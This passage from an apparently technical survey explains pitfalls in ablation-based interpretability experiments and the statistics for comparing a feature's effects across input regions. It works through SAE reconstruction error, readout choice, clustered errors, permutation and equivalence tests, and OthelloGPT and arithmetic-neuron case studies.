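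When a region test uses mean ablation, the experimenter must also choose which inputs to average over. Suppose a feature raises one logit by 1 for each unit of activation in every context. Its average activation is 6 in region A and 2 in region B, so the pooled mean over equal numbers of inputs from each region is 4.

| Replacement value | Average logit change in A | Average logit change in B |
|---|---|---|
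| Zero | −6 | −2 |
| Pooled mean, 4 | −2 | +2 |
| Each region's own mean | 0 | 0 |

With the pooled mean, the feature appears to support the token in A and suppress it in B, although it follows the same rule in both. Clamping can cause the same sign flip. Using each region's own mean avoids this false reversal, but if the effect is proportional to the activation, the average change is then zero whatever the feature does. If the reference set is ordinary text, where the feature is mostly off, the feature's mean is close to zero and the results resemble the first row.

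Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacement values on one scale. They study how later components offset an ablation, using pairs of statements that differ only in whether the claimed fact is true or false. Let a be a neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the other, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with v then gives a dose of

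λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, −1 swaps in the partner's activation, and 0 puts it halfway between them.

A neuron that favours the answer "True" might have an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, so setting the activation to zero gives a dose of 8/(3 − 5) = −4 on the true statement and 8/(5 − 3) = +4 on the false one. Both edits push the model towards "False". If the two regions are true and false statements, the effects on support for the correct answer therefore have opposite signs. Measuring the logit of "True" minus that of "False" shows that the neuron pushes in the same direction in both regions.

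Mean ablation also depends on the share of true statements in the reference set. If half are true, the average dose is zero. If three quarters are true, the average dose is +0.5 on true statements and −0.5 on false ones. Individual pairs can receive much larger doses when their two activations are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements is roughly equivalent to leaving the activation as it was half the time and swapping it for the partner's the other half.

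A replacement value can also add misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information the component carried about the input, from spoofing, in which the new value makes the model process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed any training input. To limit spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant that changes the model's predictions least, which they call optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2-small, which had to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives another an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing.

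Optimal ablation is difficult to use in a region test because the constant it finds depends on the inputs searched. If the search covers both regions together and 90% of the inputs come from A, the constant will mostly suit A, and the effect in B will include more spoofing. Searching each region separately gives two constants, so the two regions receive different interventions.

For an SAE feature, zero is a sensible first replacement value because it doesn't depend on the mix of inputs. A researcher can then repeat the comparison using a mean that gives both regions equal weight. If the regions differ with only one of these values, the difference may be due to the choice of replacement value.

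### Reconstruction error

An SAE approximates the model's state, so replacing the state with the SAE's version changes the output even if no feature has been removed. Write x for the state, x̂ for its reconstruction and e = x − x̂ for the error. If F(x) stands for the logits that follow from state x, comparing an ablated reconstruction with the unmodified model gives

F(x̂ − z · d) − F(x) = [F(x̂ − z · d) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F(x)]

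The first bracket is the effect of removing the feature from the reconstruction. The second is the effect of using the reconstruction, which is the same whichever feature the researcher chooses. Suppose the first bracket is −1 in both regions, and the second is −0.2 in A and −1.5 in B because the SAE represents B less well. The measured effect is then −1.2 in A and −2.5 in B, even though the feature has a uniform effect.

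SAEs can be much less accurate at some positions than at others. Gemma's texts begin with a special token whose internal state is so large that it dominates any average. For one of Google's released SAEs, Noël found that including this first position lowered the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5. A negative value means that the reconstruction is worse than using the average state for every token. A region that contains these special tokens could look unusual for this reason alone, so Noël recommends dropping them before calculating any pooled statistic.

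There are two ways to keep reconstruction error out of the comparison. Hoang and colleagues use the reconstruction as the baseline, so both runs contain the same error and only the first bracket remains. Guo and colleagues keep the error in the edited state, which gives

x̂ − z · d + e = x − z · d

and makes the unmodified model the right baseline.

These methods can give different answers because the later layers are nonlinear. Using the reconstruction as the baseline measures the feature's effect in a model that may already be making different predictions from the original. If this happens more often in B than in A, the comparison is partly between a normal model and an impaired one. Adding the error back avoids this but also restores anything the SAE missed. If the state in region B contains 5 units of the write direction and the SAE gives an activation of 4, the fifth unit is in the error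 and remains after the ablation. Checking how often the reconstruction changes the model's top prediction in each region shows whether the first method is safe to use.

### States the model never reaches on its own

Even an exact edit can put the model in a state that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, moved states away from their natural distribution. Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can be misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in that context.

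Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit of three ReLU units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and the third unit stays at zero on every natural input. Class B contains two kinds of input, and adding the average difference between the classes to either kind changes its classification to A. For the first kind, the new score is 0.25 and comes from the first unit, which is also active on natural class-A inputs. For the second, it is 0.5 and comes entirely from the third unit. If the two kinds were treated as regions, the effect would look twice as large in the second, but that larger effect would come from a mechanism the circuit never uses on natural inputs.

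In an extended version of the circuit, the same intervention produces class A if a context variable is below 0.75 and class C if it is above. Without the intervention, values between 0.75 and 1 never produce class C. The intervention therefore creates a dependence on context that the natural behaviour lacks, which is the kind of difference region tests are meant to detect.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that an edited state's distance from natural states did not reliably show which interventions to distrust. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. They then scored how well each distance measure separated interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway from those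 that succeeded properly, on a scale from 0 to 1 where guessing scores 0.5. On a task involving "he" and "she", two common measures scored 0.21 to 0.46, which means that the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states.

Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded each later neuron's activation range in natural runs with the same output, forced the neurons back into those ranges after an intervention, and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

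In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that one kind of failure is rare, but the check detected no more than 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unnatural. Liu and Chen also swapped or shifted states instead of ablating single SAE features, so their rates may not apply here. A researcher can still use the method in a region test by forcing later neurons into their natural ranges separately in A and B. If the difference between the regions disappears, it probably came from the intervention. Strong steering is more likely than ablation to produce unnatural states, so it also requires checking whether the model still writes coherent text.

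### Choosing the readout

The same intervention can look uniform or uneven depending on how the researcher measures the output. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of coming next, and ablating a feature lowers the logit of the correct one by 1.0 in both regions. Before the ablation, the model gives the two tokens similar probabilities in region A but puts most of the probability on one of them in region B.

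| Readout | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the correct token's logit | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Probability of the correct token | 0.600 → 0.356 | 0.990 → 0.973 |
| Change in probability | −0.244 | −0.017 |
| KL divergence | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Is the correct token still on top? | No | Yes |

The effect is uniform when measured by logit, about 15 times as large in A when measured by probability, and present only in A when measured by accuracy. The results differ because the same logit change produces a smaller change in probability when the probability is already close to 0 or 1. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22 but adds less than one percentage point.

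The choice of metric can change how important a token position appears. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda looked for the positions where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. With one way of corrupting the prompt, their ratio for the importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference (the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one).

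Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so part of a logit change may have no effect on them. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that probabilities help separate changes specific to the tokens of interest from general shifts across the vocabulary. Subtracting one token's logit from another's also cancels any shift they share.

A shift shared by all logits can badly distort the cosine between two regions' effects. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and ablation lowers one token's logit by 3 in region A and a different token's logit by 3 in region B, so the cosine between the effects is 0. If ablation also lowers every logit by 0.1 in both regions, the cosine rises to 0.98, although this extra change doesn't affect the predictions. Researchers should therefore subtract the average change across the vocabulary from each entry of Δ before comparing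 directions. In this example, the subtraction brings the cosine back to almost exactly 0.

KL divergence covers the whole output but can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a feature supports a token or suppresses it. That distinction matters because 46% of ablations in Noël's data raised the probability of the model's top token. For small edits, KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, while logit changes grow in proportion to it. If a feature fires twice as strongly in A as in B and has the same effect per unit of activation, ablating it will produce about four times as much KL divergence in A. Dividing by the size of the edit still leaves a twofold difference.

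This division reversed a conclusion when Noël compared the most rarely firing features of a trained SAE with similar features of an untrained one. The trained features had 0.683 times the effect of the untrained ones by raw KL divergence, but 1.687 times the effect per unit of edit size. Both differences were statistically significant. For a region test, it makes sense to report both figures, because the raw one measures the feature's total contribution in each region and the other measures its effect at equal strength.

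Accuracy is the easiest readout to understand, but it records only changes in the top answer. In Noël's experiments, ablating a single feature changed the model's top token in 1.7% to 11.0% of cases, so a researcher measuring accuracy would need many inputs to detect a difference between regions. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda prefer logit difference to an accuracy-based measure of an intervention's success. Heimersheim and Nanda write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that agreement between several readouts is stronger evidence than any one of them, and that they trust logit difference most when the readouts disagree. If two regions differ in probability or accuracy but not in logit difference, the most likely explanation is that the model was more certain in one of them before the intervention.

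## Deciding whether a difference between regions is real

Even if a feature has a uniform effect, its measured average effect will differ slightly between two regions, because each average comes from a limited sample of text. Before interpreting a difference, a researcher has to estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

Suppose that ablating a feature lowers the correct token's logit by an average of 1.20 over 200 tokens in region A and 0.80 over 200 tokens in region B. The standard error of an average describes how much it would typically vary if the researcher repeated the measurement on new samples of the same size. Here it is 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

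√(0.10² + 0.12²) = 0.156

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 0.40 / 0.156 = 2.56. If the true effects were equal, z would be at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.09 to 0.71.

### Comparing effects, not significance levels

A common mistake is to test each region's effect against zero and conclude that the regions differ if only one effect is significant. Suppose the estimated drop is 1.0 in both regions, but region B has fewer inputs, so the standard errors are 0.3 in A and 0.9 in B. The z-values are 3.3 and 1.1, and only the effect in A is significant even though the estimates are identical.

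Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, warn against concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. Two p-values can be far apart even when the estimates don't differ significantly. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which most would dismiss. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between the estimates has a z-score of only about 1.1.

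The mistake was widespread in neuroscience. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles from leading journals, 157 of which had reason to compare two effects. Of those, 78 tested the difference and 79 compared significance levels instead at least once. In about a third of the faulty cases, the correct test would clearly have been significant anyway. Two significant results don't show that the effects are equal either. In the worked example, the drops are 12 and 6.7 standard errors from zero, and the difference between them still needs its own test.

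### Tokens from the same prompt

The calculation above treats the 200 tokens in each region as independent. If they come from 20 prompts with ten tokens each, tokens in the same prompt share a topic, a style and much of their context, so their effects tend to be similar. Suppose that the correlation between two tokens' effects in the same prompt is 0.3. With m tokens per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

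√(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = √(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 1.92

The standard errors become 0.19 and 0.23, so z falls from 2.56 to 1.33 and the p-value rises from 0.01 to about 0.18. The 95% interval for the difference is now −0.19 to 0.99.

The 200 tokens, ten from each of 20 prompts, carry as much information as 54 independent ones. Taking 20 tokens from each prompt would raise this number only to 60, while doubling the number of prompts would raise it to 108. If every prompt contributes the same number of tokens, averaging the effects within each prompt and treating the 20 averages as the data gives the right standard error.

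The correction can be even larger in practice. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), as cited in the *evalci* paper (2026), found that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

Noël connects this problem to *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), in which the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised experiments that compared, for example, people's responses to a few nouns and a few verbs. In their statistical analysis, researchers allowed for variation between people but treated the chosen words as the whole language. A significant result therefore supported a claim about those words, not about nouns and verbs in general. Psychologists responded by treating both the people and the words as random samples.

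A region test makes the same error if it ignores which prompt each token came from. The z of 2.56 is evidence that the difference would recur on new tokens from the same 40 prompts, but a researcher usually wants to know whether it would recur on new prompts. If the prompts come from a few templates with different names filled in, the templates are the real sample, since twenty prompts built from one template can't show that a result holds for other wordings.

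Prompts that contain tokens from both regions make the comparison more precise. The researcher can subtract one region's average from the other's within each prompt and test whether the mean difference is zero. If the two averages have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error of the difference in the example falls from 0.30 to 0.21 and z rises from 1.33 to 1.87. Separate error bars for the two regions don't show this correlation, so a reader can't use them to judge a paired comparison.

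### More than two regions

With four regions there are six pairs to compare. Cochran's Q tests all the regions at once. Medical statisticians use it to check whether several studies of a treatment found the same effect, and Kulinskaya, Dollinger and Bjørkestøl (2009), in *Testing for Homogeneity in Meta-Analysis*, give its definition. Let D_i be the average effect in region i and s_i its standard error. Each region gets a weight w_i = 1 / s_i², so more precise averages count for more. If D̄ is the weighted average of all the D_i, then

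Q = w₁(D₁ − D̄)² + w₂(D₂ − D̄)² + … + w_k(D_k − D̄)²

If the true effects are all equal, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value. With two independent regions, Q equals z².

The approximation treats the standard errors as known. Kulinskaya and colleagues note that it is inaccurate for moderate samples. *Misunderstandings about Q and ‘Cochran's Q test' in meta‐analysis* (2015) reports that Cochran deliberately did not use Q itself for this test. With only 20 prompts per region, shuffling the region labels, as described below, is a safer way to get the p-value.

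A small p-value also doesn't mean that the differences are large. Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses*, propose reporting

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

which estimates the share of the variation between results that is due to real differences and not to chance (negative values count as zero). In one set of 135 drug trials, Q was highly significant (p = 0.005) but I² was only 26%. In another set of eight trials, Q was not significant (p = 0.09) although I² was 44%. A feature tested on thousands of prompts resembles the first case, since even trivial differences will be significant.

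### Differences of size and differences of sign

Q doesn't distinguish a feature that supports a token in every region, but more strongly in some, from one that supports it in some regions and suppresses it in others. *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets* (Gail and Simon, 1985) introduced a test for the second pattern. The test adds up the squared z-values of the regions with positive effects, does the same for the regions with negative effects, and takes the smaller sum. It detects a reversal only if this smaller sum is large, because a credible reversal needs strong evidence of both positive and negative effects.

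The table shows how much ablation lowers one logit for three invented features, with a standard error of 0.2 in every region. A negative number means ablation raises the logit. The Gail–Simon p-values use the formula that Held (2024) programmed in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*.

| Feature | Drop in regions 1 to 4 | Q | p-value for Q | Smaller sum | Gail–Simon p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
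| T | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 20 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.88 |
| U | 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 | 20 | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.005 |
| V | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, −0.3 | 18.75 | 0.0003 | 2.25 | 0.24 |

T and U have the same Q, but only U shows a reversal. The regions clearly differ for V, but the evidence that the feature suppresses the token in region 4 is weak, because the estimate there, −0.3, is only 1.5 standard errors below zero.

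Reversals are typically hard to confirm, as with V. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, simulated six patterns of medical effects that included real reversals. The ordinary test for differences was significant in 77% to 100% of the simulated trials, while the Gail–Simon test was significant in only 4% to 76%. The Gail–Simon test did worst when there was a large effect in one direction and small effects in the other. With two regions, it requires each effect to be significant in its own direction, so the smaller region largely determines how many prompts a researcher needs.

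Boos and colleagues also point out that a difference can matter without a reversal, as when a treatment helps half of the groups and does nothing for the rest. They divide the standard deviation of the true effects by the size of their average, and tentatively treat a ratio above 0.5 as important. The estimated ratio for T is 0.48, while the ratio for U has no finite value because the average is zero.

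A difference in the sign of the effect between regions is stronger evidence against a single simple rule than a difference in its size. If the feature fires more strongly in one region, ablating it to zero can have a larger effect there, but stronger firing alone can't reverse the effect's sign.

### Comparing whole vectors of logits

When the researcher records every logit, they compare two regions by taking the cosine between their average vectors. Sampling error lowers this cosine even if the true averages are identical, because each measured average contains its own random errors. The researcher therefore needs to know what cosine two samples from the same region would give.

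To find out, the researcher divides the prompts of region A into two random halves, averages the effects in each half and takes the cosine between the averages. Let L be the length of the true average effect, V the variance of a single prompt's effect summed over all logits, and n the number of prompts in each half. If the errors are spread over many tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

L² / (L² + V/n)

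With L = 3, V = 90 and n = 10, the cosine expected when the directions are the same is 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 between half of region A and half of region B would therefore not be evidence of a difference in direction.

Both cosines should use the same number of prompts. In this example, if the true effects were equal, the averages over all 20 prompts in each region would have an expected cosine of 0.67. Comparing that with the 0.5 between halves would make the two regions look more alike than two halves of the same region.

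The halves also allow a rough correction for noise. Let c_AA and c_BB be the cosines between halves of the same region, and c_AB the cosine between a half of A and a half of B, each averaged over many random divisions. The estimated cosine between the true averages is

c_AB / √(c_AA · c_BB)

If c_AA and c_BB are both 0.5 and c_AB is 0.25, the corrected value is 0.5, so the true averages point in different directions. If c_AA is close to zero, region A has no reliable average direction, and the corrected value means little. c_AA can be close to zero because there are too few prompts or because the effects within the region point in many different directions.

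A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming any particular distribution. The researcher measures the difference between the regions, for instance as one minus the cosine, then repeatedly shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the prompts and measures it again. Suppose 149 of 9,999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one. The real arrangement is counted too, so the p-value is (149 + 1) / (9,999 + 1) = 0.015.

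The shuffle has to move whole prompts between the groups. Tokens from the same prompt are similar, so shuffling them individually would spread each prompt across both groups and make the shuffled averages too alike. The real difference would then look more unusual than it is. If each prompt contains tokens from both regions, the researcher instead swaps the two region labels within randomly chosen prompts.

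Very small samples can't produce a significant result this way. With three prompts per region, there are only ten ways to divide the six prompts into two groups of three, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. With four per region, there are 35 ways, and the minimum is 0.029.

Shuffling also assumes that the labels make no difference, even to the size and spread of the effects. If the effects in A point the same way as those in B but vary much more, that alone can produce a small p-value. The corrected cosine helps show whether the direction itself differs.

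### Regions found by searching

These tests assume that the researcher chose the regions without looking at the effects. Suppose a feature has a perfectly uniform effect, but someone tries 100 independent ways of dividing its active set and keeps the one with the largest difference. Half the time, that division will have a z above 2.7 or below −2.7, which looks more convincing than the 2.56 in the worked example.

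In *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Athey and Imbens (2015) illustrate the problem using a simple rule that divides a sample only if the measured difference between two groups exceeds a threshold. The measured difference is correct on average over all possible samples, but too large on average over those that pass the threshold, because errors that enlarge the difference also make it more likely to exceed the threshold. Their solution, honest estimation, uses one part of the data to choose the groups and another to measure the effects.

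They tested this on simulated experiments with known true effects. When they used the same data for both purposes, 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 74% to 89% of the time, depending on the method and the setting. With separate data, the intervals contained it 89% to 92% of the time.

Splitting the data can make predictions less accurate. In *Honesty in Causal Forests*, Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) compared the two approaches on 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that honest estimation could require up to 27% more data to predict individual effects equally well. They argue against using it automatically, but their aim was accurate prediction, and they agree that reusing the data exaggerates the differences between groups. A researcher testing whether a difference exists needs to avoid that exaggeration. The researcher can usually get fresh data by running the model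 on more text, although a rarely active feature may require a lot of it.

The fresh data should come from different documents, not just different tokens. Noël withdrew five claims during one project. Every proposed mechanism that held up on 96 sequences of text failed on 384, even though each had been statistically significant and replicated across subsets.

### Many features and many partitions

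Running many tests produces false positives even on fresh data. A researcher who tests 500 features with four partitions each runs 2,000 tests. If every effect were uniform, about 100 of the tests would give p-values below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 2,000 = 0.000025, which requires a z of about 4.2. This keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5%. A permutation test then needs at least 39,999 shuffles, because 9,999 can't produce a p-value below 0.0001.

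This standard suits a claim about one feature picked from a large search. A researcher surveying how many features have non-uniform effects may accept a few mistakes and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is no greater than 0.05 · k / m, and reports the first k results. For example, if the 80th of 2,000 p-values is 0.0019, it is below its limit of 0.002. If no later p-value is within its own limit, the researcher reports 80 findings and can expect about four of them to be false.

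Partitions of the same active set often overlap, which makes their tests correlated and the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. A permutation test can account for the overlap. In each shuffle, the researcher randomly reassigns the prompts' effects, recalculates z for every partition and records the largest value. An observed difference is significant if its z exceeds the recorded value in at least 95% of the shuffles. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes a related method that uses permutation to set a threshold for reversals when researchers search many patient characteristics in a trial. Both the Bonferroni correction and the permutation test must include the partitions that the researcher tried and abandoned.

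### Showing that an effect is uniform

After the correction for prompts, the difference in the worked example has a z of 1.33, which is not significant. But its 95% interval reaches 0.99, so the true difference could be larger than the effect in region B. As Higgins and colleagues write about Q, a non-significant result is not evidence that the effects are the same.

Showing that an effect is uniform across regions requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher sets a margin, which is the largest difference between regions that still counts as uniform. The null hypothesis is that the true difference exceeds this margin, rather than that it is zero, and the test looks for evidence against it. In the standard version, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference above the margin and one against a difference below its negative. Both tests reject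 their hypotheses at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between these two limits.

The table applies a margin of 0.3 to the worked example and three other invented results.

| Difference | Standard error | z | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 | −0.09 to 0.89 | Undecided |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.21 | Uniform within the margin |
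| 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.33 | 0.05 to 0.15 | A real difference, but within the margin |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 5.33 | 0.55 to 1.05 | Not uniform |

An ordinary significance test would treat the first two results alike, although only the second supports uniformity. It would also group the third with the fourth, although the third difference is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

The margin needs a justification. It could be based on a fixed fraction of the feature's average effect, or on the smallest logit change that would affect the model's top prediction on typical inputs. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the interval can make almost any result count as uniform.

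Equivalence tests need large samples. In the worked example, with ten tokens per prompt and a true difference of zero, the researcher would need about 172 prompts per region instead of 20 to have an 80% chance of showing that the effects differ by less than 0.3. When comparing whole vectors, the researcher also has to test whether their directions match, for instance by requiring the lower confidence limit of the corrected cosine to exceed 0.9. If there are several regions, every pair has to pass. Even then, the conclusion covers only the regions tested, and dividing the same active set differently could still reveal a difference.

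## Tests with known rules: Othello and arithmetic

In board games and arithmetic, the rules are known before any intervention, so a researcher can use them to define the regions and predict which logits should change in each. Several experiments of this kind come close to a region test, although most ablate groups of neurons and compare inputs where a rule applies with inputs where it doesn't.

### Legal moves in Othello

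A move in Othello is legal only if it flips at least one disc. The shortest pattern that allows this is three squares in a line: a blank square, an opposing disc, then a disc of the player to move. A move to the blank square may be legal because of a row, a column, a diagonal, or several of these at once.

Singh and colleagues used their decision trees to find neurons that detect particular patterns. They trained the trees on 6,000 games, with 320 yes-or-no facts about each position as input. These facts covered the state of every square (mine, theirs or blank), the last move and the squares it flipped. They marked each end point of a tree as "on" or "off", depending on how high an activation it predicts. Given a pattern such as "C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", their program lists the neurons whose trees have a path to an "on" end point that the pattern satisfies.

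The trees fit about 45% of the neurons in layer 5 well (913 of 2,048), with an R² above 0.7. R² is the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that its tree predicts. When Singh and colleagues replaced the activations of the well-fitted neurons with the trees' predictions, in several layers at once, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their averages, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

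This doesn't show that a neuron matters for one pattern in particular. To test that, Singh and colleagues compared diagonal patterns with row or column patterns, the earlier example of a control region. They did this for each of the 60 playable squares, on positions from 500 games. The target and control patterns were assigned at random, so any general difference between diagonals and rows or columns should average out.

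| Effect on the legal square | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability below 5% of its original value | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
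| Probability below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The 48-square version leaves out the 12 squares around the four starting discs, where the ablation was less selective. Singh and colleagues suspect these squares share more of their neurons. Because they dropped the squares after seeing the results, the 60-square figures are the safer estimate of the overall effect.

The size of the contrast depends heavily on the readout. Over 48 squares, the target effect is twice the control effect by probability, 2.7 times by logit and ten times by the 1% threshold. To fall below 1% of its original probability, a square has to lose about 4.6 units of logit relative to the other moves, far more than the average drop. The threshold therefore counts only extreme cases, and a moderate difference between two averages can produce a large ratio between the counts. The logit figures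 give a better idea of the typical effect.

Accuracy hardly changed. In the 60-square test, it fell from 99.996% to 99.4% in the target positions. The model was trained on random legal moves, so it gives every legal move about the same probability and every illegal move almost none. A legal square counts as an error only if its logit drops below that of some illegal square. In one position, the ablation cut the logit of D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, but the illegal squares were at about 2.2, so the prediction still counted as correct.

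### Why the effect is incomplete

In most positions, ablating the neurons did not lower the square's logit to the level of the illegal squares, as it would have if they were the only neurons that made the square look legal. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. These may include neurons whose rules are too long for a four-level tree, or computations that several neurons or attention heads carry out together. Backup mechanisms may also compensate for the ablation.

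The neurons were not expected to matter in the control positions. One likely reason for the drop of 0.7 there is that a neuron's rule can contain several patterns. A neuron that detects both the diagonal and the row would be on the target list and would also be active in the control positions. Both patterns also require the square to be blank, so a neuron that mainly responds to the blank square could contribute in both sets of positions.

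Maar's work on the same model is further evidence against treating it as a collection of rule neurons. Maar tested whether single neurons implement flipping rules, each defined by a square, a direction and the number of discs to flip. As already described, the test had limited success, so it gives little support to the idea that single neurons carry out the flips. Singh and colleagues also credit Maar with finding circuits that pass on changes of ownership across the game without following any local rule.

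These findings are mostly about how the model represents the board, while the ablations above are about how it computes legal moves from that representation, so both can be true. The trees fit best in layers 5 and 6, which makes those layers a good place to start looking for neurons with clear rules.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) note in *From States to Dynamics* that research on OthelloGPT's individual neurons has concentrated on flipping and flanking, although a move can also be illegal because the square is occupied or because it is the other player's turn. They also found that the probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. If one pattern tends to occur later than another, a region test could confuse the effect of the pattern with the effect of the move number.

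### Arithmetic heuristics

Language models appear to use a similar mixture of partial rules for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. For each operation, they selected the 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers that most affected the answer. Many of these neurons fire on a recognisable numerical pattern, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even operand, a particular digit or two equal operands.

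A neuron counted as following a heuristic that covers k prompts if the heuristic covered at least 60% of the k prompts on which the neuron was most active. By this standard, 91% of the selected neurons followed at least one heuristic, and many followed several.

Nikankin and colleagues then set all of a heuristic's neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts where the heuristic applied and 100 where it didn't. Accuracy on the prompts where it applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

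They give two reasons why the model still solved most of the problems. Some neurons fail to fire on prompts that their heuristic should cover, and each answer depends on several heuristics, so the remaining heuristics can still produce it. A second experiment supports this explanation. For each prompt, they ablated neurons from all the heuristics that applied to it, which reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

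The matching procedure weakens the first comparison. With a threshold of 60%, up to 40% of a neuron's strongest prompts can fall outside its heuristic, so some neurons were probably active on the prompts where the heuristic didn't apply. For heuristics that promote results directly, the procedure also multiplies the activation by the logit that the neuron's write direction gives to the correct answer, so the label depends on the neuron's expected effect as well as on when it fires. This makes it less surprising that ablation hurts performance most on the matching prompts. A region test should define its regions from the operands and activations alone.

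### The same calculation in three formats

The arithmetic heuristics came from prompts written in symbols. Naganna and colleagues tested whether the same neurons play the same role when a calculation appears as Python code or a word problem. In three Llama-3 models, they ranked neurons by importance separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included less important ones.

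Ablating only the shared neurons quickly degraded the model's arithmetic in every format, while ablating random sets of the same size had little effect. The model kept nearly all its performance on addition and subtraction when all late-layer neurons except about 100 to 500 shared ones per layer were fixed at their averages.

They also looked at calculations that the model solved in one format but failed in another. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 96.9% of multiplications in code but only 75.4% in symbols. For each calculation, they copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer from code or word problems into symbolic prompts corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90% of failures, but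 copying from code gave more variable results. Copying random neurons corrected almost no failures.

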